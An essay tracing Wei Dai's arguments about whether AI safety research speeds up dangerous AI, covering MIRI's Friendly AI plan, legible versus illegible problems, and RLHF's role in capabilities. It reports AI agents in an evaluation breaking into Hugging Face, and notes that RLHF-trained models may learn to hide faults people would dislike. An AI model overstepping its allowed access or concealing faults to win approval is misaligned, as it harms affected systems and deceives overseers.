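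Commenters raised two good objections to the rest of the argument. The first was that people build things with accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence, which is how one species built both windmills and space shuttles, so ordinary humans might succeed given enough time. Dai answered that they didn't have enough time, since uploads or enhanced humans would probably arrive within a century anyway. The second was that economic and political pressure would produce an AI within a few decades, too soon for smarter humans to help, and that smarter humans might give in to the same pressure.

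Dai agreed that time was short but thought a project to build a Friendly AI directly would also be too slow. He expected it to spur competitors on and to leak ideas and code to people who cared less about safety. Its members would also find it hard to campaign against AI while building one. He expected smarter humans to see the danger more clearly. They would also find it less of an extra effort to make an AI Friendly, so they would be less tempted to skip the safety work.

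### The argument with MIRI

Links to the 2012 post kept appearing in arguments about the institute's plans. One appeared in May 2012 under the critique by Karnofsky, who suspected that the institute's arguments would make an AI catastrophe more likely if people accepted them. Another appeared in June 2013 under the tiling announcement. The clearest case came that August under Dai's own post *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*, where he complained that MIRI often ignored his criticisms of its strategy and asked for its opinion of two of his earlier posts.

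*Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* was apparently one of them, because a late reply from someone working with MIRI appears beneath it. The commenter says that finding a new framing for talks about AI risk had been on their to-do list for several months, and invites Dai to help. So MIRI took the post as advice on presentation, which it partly was, but Dai had also said that some research does harm, and the commenter doesn't address that.

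The August post argued that designing a Friendly AI means making philosophical assumptions that might then govern the world forever, and that philosophers have fully solved virtually none of their significant problems. Dai told Yudkowsky he feared that MIRI would solve the problems incorrectly "while thinking that you've solved them correctly", not that it would fail and waste its donors' money. He also mentioned in passing that shorter AI timelines were a downside of MIRI's work.

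Paul Christiano proposed a way to weigh that cost. He tentatively favoured anything that sped up the onset of serious safety work twice as much as it sped up AI, and he considered ten times as much a clear win. He had once been content with 1.1 times, but Shulman persuaded him to raise the figure. If something brings AI one year closer, a ratio of two adds a year between the start of serious safety work and the arrival of AI, while a ratio of 1.1 adds about five weeks.

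Christiano thought Dai would reject the bargain at any ratio. Dai said that this wasn't his argument, but his model makes the bargain look poor. He expected capabilities to advance in spurts, each with a new design. He thought much of the safety work for a design could begin only once the design existed, which limits how much an early start can help. Careful developers would then fall behind after every spurt, while others immediately deployed and copied their systems. Dai concluded that only a *singleton*, a single authority able to control development worldwide, could prevent this.

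Dai was still going to a MIRI workshop on decision theory. When someone asked why, if he worried about adding fuel to the fire, he said that he was human, had conflicting motivations, and was really curious about where the participants would take the subject.

### Relitigating the race

Dai returned to the dispute in December 2025 with *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. He argued that MIRI's plan to build a Friendly AI was bad even if, as he expected its defenders to say, nobody in 2013 could have known how hard alignment would be. MIRI would have relied on its own controversial metaethics, and a small team could easily have missed hidden safety problems. The plan would also have given a few people enormous power and exposed everyone to a danger most people had not agreed to. Dai also blamed the plan for encouraging the race. He had been saying some of this since 2004, when he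 urged the institute to publicise the dangers and study ways of enhancing human intelligence.

The first version of Dai's post said that MIRI meant to build a Friendly AI "to take over the world". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, objected. He thought trying to take over the world was very different from advising whoever builds a very powerful AI to use it to prevent hostile ones. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, remembered discussions there of drastic acts such as melting all the world's specialised AI chips, but thought it was unclear how far MIRI itself intended to act. Dai changed the wording to "a world-altering Friendly AI".

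The evidence supports the milder wording for the early years. In a video posted in 2011, Yudkowsky said the institute existed to build a Friendly AI: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." The matter was less settled by October 2013, when Karnofsky was still asking, in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), whether MIRI should be thinking mainly about building its own AI or about producing research for others to use. Within a few years MIRI had turned to a more limited AI for particular tasks. Habryka's memories are mostly of this later period, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

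Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a more damaging objection, though he warned that about a quarter of his comment was devil's advocacy. He argued that listing the faults of MIRI's plan proves little, because MIRI's supporters had always admitted that the plan was very bad and said every other plan was worse. He added that most of the faults would apply to anyone who built a superintelligence. When he asked what the alternative was, Dai quoted his own 2011 paragraph about cloning, embryo selection and delay. That proposal is still close to Dai's position, since an EA Forum user describes Dai's "plan A" as an AI pause combined with work on human intelligence.

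Byrnes doubts that more geniuses would help. Most of today's geniuses don't work on Friendly AI, and he thinks they have done more to advance unFriendly AI. The simplest prediction is that extra geniuses would speed up both capabilities and alignment, so the world would reach the same bad outcome sooner. If superintelligence is 30 years away and an alignment solution is 40, doubling the speed of both shortens those times to 15 and 20 years, and the solution still comes too late. Dai hoped that smarter people would see the danger, but Byrnes finds intelligence and good judgement about AI more or less unrelated in the people he observes. Parents could perhaps select embryos for personality too, but the science doesn't exist yet, and he sees no reason to expect parents to favour personalities that would help.

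Byrnes has the better case about what geniuses would choose to work on. His only evidence is his impression of the people around him, but Dai's 2011 prediction had even less evidence behind it. However, Byrnes's model assumes that ordinary researchers would eventually find a solution and that geniuses would only find it faster. Dai suspected that ordinary researchers might never solve the problem. If he is right, a solution might be possible only with geniuses, which matters a great deal if someone is also holding AI back.

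The plan therefore depends on a long delay. If superintelligence arrives in 2030, as some forecasters now expect, a child conceived today will be only about three years old.

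## When safety research brings the deadline forward

Dai returned to his 2012 argument in November 2025, after learning that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Dai had often said that he wanted more philosophers in the field, yet the news made him feel bad, and at first he couldn't explain why. He posted his eventual explanation on LessWrong as *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). In it, he argued that some safety research does much the same thing as the progress he had condemned in 2012, which only brings the deadline closer.

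### Legible and illegible problems

Dai calls a safety problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and *illegible* if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI, or let anyone else deploy one, while a problem they understand remains unsolved. Once researchers solve it, leaders have one less reason to wait, so the AI comes out sooner. That leaves less time to solve the illegible problems, and leaders won't delay deployment for problems they don't recognize.

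Suppose that engineers can have a superintelligence ready in year 28, but that solving a legible problem takes until year 30 and solving an illegible one takes until year 40. If leaders wait until the legible problem is solved, they deploy in year 30, so the margin on the illegible problem is −10 years, as in the earlier example.

| | Margin if leaders wait for problems they can see | Margin if leaders deploy anyway |
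|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | −10 | −12 |
| Researchers solve the legible problem two years sooner | −12 | −12 |
| Someone makes the illegible problem legible in time | 0 | −12 |

If leaders wait, solving the legible problem early does as much damage as Project A, which was pure capabilities work. Making the illegible problem legible removes the whole shortfall, even though nobody solves the problem any sooner. Dai therefore considers making a problem legible almost as good as solving it. He ranks making it legible above working on it directly, because developers may never use a solution to a problem they don't believe in.

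Once researchers succeed in drawing attention to an illegible problem, further work on it may start to do harm, so Dai wants them to move on to another one. A commenter objected that problems become legible gradually, and that trying to solve a half-legible problem is often a good way to make people notice it. The objection seems right, and Dai had said that legibility is a spectrum and that he was simplifying it.

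Many readers asked for examples. Dai found the legible ones easy: most companies won't release an AI that says it wants to exterminate humanity or helps terrorists build bioweapons on demand. He was reluctant to name illegible ones, since people who can't see a problem will probably conclude from the example that it isn't real. A few days later he listed some anyway, in *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize* (2025):

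- AI may give people enormous power, for instance over space colonies or vast virtual worlds, and the power may corrupt their values or reveal how bad those values already were.
- AI may manipulate people, even if nobody intends it to.
- Human morality may owe a lot to competition for status, which amplifies random parts of human values with frightening results.
- Agents that coordinate much better than humans may concentrate resources and power in very few hands.

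An AI that does what its users want could still cause most of these. Dai therefore criticises MIRI's public campaigning for concentrating too much on a takeover by misaligned AI. He thinks this focus would lead policymakers to see no further reason to hold back if someone announced an alignment breakthrough.

### The case of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a hard case for everyone in this dispute, because alignment researchers developed it and it helped turn language models into products. A language model first learns to predict text, which gives it a lot of knowledge but doesn't make it good at following instructions. In RLHF, people compare the model's answers and pick the better ones. A second model learns from these choices to predict which answers people will like, and developers adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

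RLHF made models much more usable. Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, recounts some of the evidence in *What just happened?* (2026). OpenAI's labelers preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of a model over 100 times larger that had learned only from examples. Beth Barnes pointed out that this probably exaggerates the benefit, since the smaller model was trained to please labelers. But Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said of its early chatbot that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* guessed that ChatGPT did as much for capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, and gave RLHF most of the credit.

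Paul Christiano was the obvious person to answer for this because he had run OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work from 2017 to 2020, though he denied that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment. He thought RLHF mattered little commercially because training on examples of good dialogue would have worked nearly as well. Ngo doubts this, partly because an early Bing chatbot without RLHF behaved erratically. Another commenter on the post argued that somebody else would have done the work anyway, since John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, already specialised in reinforcement learning. These defences reduce the credit Christiano deserves as well as the blame. If others would soon have developed RLHF, his early start gained safety researchers only a little time with it.

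His better defence is that RLHF was a prerequisite. People will eventually have to supervise AIs whose work they can't check unaided, and one proposal is *debate*, in which AIs argue against each other and a person judges. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on this kind of supervision, argued in a comment on Ngo's post that researchers had to study RLHF first. Otherwise, if debate seemed to work, they couldn't tell whether the debating had helped or only the human feedback that came with it.

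Dai had anticipated the defence. In his terms, an illegible problem such as supervising very capable AI may depend on a legible one such as aligning today's models. He would question how strong the dependence is and how promising the existing approaches are. He would also ask Christiano whether some even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

If RLHF really is a prerequisite, it is like Project B, and its value depends on how much closer it brings both the deadline and the solution. The record so far is not very good. Ngo says that most of the principled supervision methods RLHF was supposed to lead to never arrived, and that Anthropic instead handed more and more of the supervision to AIs. Marks thinks Ngo underrates what the work achieved, but RLHF's help to the industry is much easier to see than its help with the harder problem.

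### Do leaders wait?

Many commenters rejected Dai's premise that leaders wait for problems they can see. One called it "the halt assumption" and pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok had its "MechaHitler" episode. Another expected competition to make leaders deploy a system even if someone had shown them a 20% chance of catastrophic unsolved problems.

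Dai replied that the conclusion still follows if one replaces "legible safety problems" with problems that are likely to hold up deployment. The warning then holds, but it is much narrower and mainly covers faults that embarrass a company or spoil its product, which RLHF was very good at fixing. The advice to make more problems legible still fails, because leaders who ignore dangers they can see won't delay deployment for newly legible ones either.

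Events in 2026 gave the objection more support. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the independent evaluator METR (2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The problem was very legible, and OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", but it kept releasing new models that autumn. The agents were also still under evaluation, which supports another commenter's warning to Dai that a disaster can begin during testing or training, before anyone decides to deploy.

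But AI leaders also publicly supported slowing down. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies in September, alleging that this support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one. So leaders may understand a problem and still not wait, because their companies would fall behind if they waited alone and could be sued if they waited together.

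Anthropic apparently once held back a release on its own, but OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway. Amodei has said that Anthropic had a usable chatbot before then and didn't release it for fear of accelerating the race, though the commenter who cited this wanted confirmation from someone with less at stake.

### Is work on legible problems still worthwhile?

One commenter used Carlsmith's new job to argue that a lot of legible safety work doesn't affect when dangerous AI arrives. The commenter thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to delay a model because its specification (a document describing how the AI should behave) was mediocre. If Carlsmith stayed away, the commenter argued, the specification would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. This is a good answer to Dai's worry about Carlsmith, and it is consistent with the narrower version of Dai's argument.

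The same commenter thought the best time to work on a problem is probably when it is most legible, shortly before AI becomes dangerously capable, because researchers can then run experiments on it. Dai had compared legible and illegible problems assuming they were equally tractable, but a problem often becomes legible because somebody can demonstrate it, which also makes it easier to work on.

The LessWrong user Raemon defended Dai in 2026, in the comments on Ngo's post. Raemon argued that companies will solve legible problems anyway, and that solving them sooner doesn't give anybody more time to use the results. Raemon thought it better to spend the years beforehand on problems that are harder to think about and less useful commercially. Someone replied that a problem can be legible enough for a company to want to solve it without being legible enough for the world to pause until it is solved.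 I think this is the strongest reply to Dai's argument. In that case the company works on the problem but won't wait for the answer, so extra researchers may make the AI safer without making it arrive much sooner.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, complained instead that the usual ways of solving legible problems, mainly RLHF, make the illegible ones worse. For example, a model trained to win people's approval could learn to hide faults they would dislike. Wentworth doesn't worry much that solving legible problems gives leaders false confidence.

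Wentworth distrusted Dai's version because it is an argument against doing something good in case others react badly, and the standard reply is "good things are good". Dai answered that capabilities researchers could say the same, since a more capable AI also does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. Wentworth's point about direct damage avoids that difficulty because it doesn't depend on how leaders react.

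Dai was amazed that nobody seemed to have written down his argument in two or three decades of discussion about the dangers of AI. A reader thought that the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris had made its core point in a 2023 talk. Shlegeris imagined a company close to deploying a transformative AI and handling alignment as well as it could, and asked what research done now would improve its plan. The reader took such research to mean work on problems that companies can't see yet but will see by then, and admitted that this reading involved quite a lot of interpretation.

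If so, Dai and many of the researchers he criticises agree that illegible problems deserve priority but disagree about which problems those are. The researchers expect many problems to become obvious as AI improves, so they want solutions ready in advance, whereas Dai expects the philosophical ones to stay illegible. The more controversial half of Dai's argument is that work on legible problems does harm, and nothing in the reader's account of the talk implies that.

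### The 2026 retrospective

Ngo thinks RLHF was one part of a much larger failure. The alignment community planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities, which is differential progress applied to AI. He argues that the community instead did a great deal to advance capabilities at all three leading companies.

At OpenAI, Amodei pushed to scale up the company's language models, arguing in part that safety researchers needed models capable enough to discuss human values with. Schulman's team built WebGPT, which could browse the internet, and Ngo remembers Schulman presenting it as alignment work because a model that can look things up may be more honest. Somebody from the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he started work on its first large language model and then led development of its RLHF chatbot. Ngo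 points out that Anthropic had to build an assistant before it could write its first paper, which was about making that assistant helpful, honest and harmless.

He doesn't claim to know that all this acceleration was bad for the world, but he is more confident that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power. He also thinks the mistakes are continuing. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes a list of his that includes alignment research that closely resembles capabilities research, "especially building automated alignment researchers", which is what Chen and colleagues were testing.

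The replies were mostly about what would have happened otherwise. Marks agreed that he would have made many of Christiano's choices, and said he should change course if those choices had made things worse, but he wasn't convinced that they had. He said that present AIs could do far more damage than they do, that people can still read much of their reasoning, and that they are useful for some work that is hard to grade. Ngo replied that much of this was luck.

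Ngo was especially critical of arguments about an *overhang*, a stock of unused resources, such as computer chips, that could make later progress very abrupt. Christiano had argued that holding back RLHF would slow progress now and make it faster later. Ngo complained that people used this reasoning to justify speeding up whichever input they were working on, and assumed that something else would remain scarce.

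A commenter replied that Ngo had misread the argument as a claim that early progress delays superintelligence. The actual argument is that if software advances early, AI becomes nearly dangerous while there are fewer chips, so the last steps take longer and researchers have more time with the systems they most need to study. This is a sensible argument, and it concerns the same testing time that matters for Dai's deadline. Another commenter thought the argument had become weaker, because investment in chips now seems likely to grow fastest just as AI begins to improve itself.

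Others said capabilities would have advanced without the alignment community. One estimated that the community had sped up progress by two to four years at most, and so thought a rule against working on capabilities would have changed little. By Dai's argument, even two years is a large effect, as Project A showed.

Withholding research has drawbacks, as Dai found when he refused to publish on decision theory. Jan Kulveit said that in early 2023 his research group in Prague discussed several promising ways to make language models more capable and chose not to write them up. The group got practically no credit for this and had trouble finding funding and keeping people. Kulveit doubts that most people can keep making such sacrifices without starting to believe whatever suits their careers.

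### AI philosophers and a long stop

After listing his illegible problems, Dai felt somewhat hopeless about explaining them all to the people who matter. One of his hopes was that future AI advisors might understand the problems and explain them to leaders. But many of the problems are philosophical, so the advisors would have to be good at philosophy. Dai considers AI's philosophical competence another largely illegible problem, and therefore a neglected one.

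A commenter wanted to make AI better at philosophy relative to its other abilities, but wasn't sure this was possible. Philosophers need to reason precisely, notice when they are confused and turn that confusion into useful questions, and these skills would make an AI more capable at almost everything. Training an AI in them might therefore be dual-use research in Dai's sense. In the discussion of Ngo's post, someone who wished people would stop training models for conceptual research said that making models better at philosophy was "probably" a mistake too, depending on the details.

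Another commenter suggested leaving most of the philosophy until after people have built a very capable AI, provided that the AI lets them correct it. The one serious drawback the commenter saw was that somebody must decide when and how to correct the AI, and public pressure could turn right answers into wrong ones. Dai's worry about human morality applies to whoever makes those decisions.

Dai now thinks that humanity "clearly shouldn't be attempting an AI transition now". He would stop AI development, patiently work out the main considerations, and attempt the transition only when people seem to have found the most important ones. He prefers stopping to other strategies because it changes the world least, which makes its effects easier to predict and unforeseen complications less likely.

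This goes well beyond his 2012 hope of slowing AI down somewhat, and he suspects that short pauses may be worth surprisingly little. Suppose there are ten independent problems, and leaving any one of them unsolved would ruin the future. If people have a 50% chance of solving each, their chance of solving all ten is about 0.1%. Raising the chance for each problem to 60% raises the overall chance to only 0.6%, while going from 90% to 100% raises it from 35% to 100%. On these assumptions, most of the benefit comes near the end of a long pause.

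Leaders would stop for that long only if they took account of problems they can't see. Dai suggests that persuading them that such problems probably exist may work better than explaining each one.
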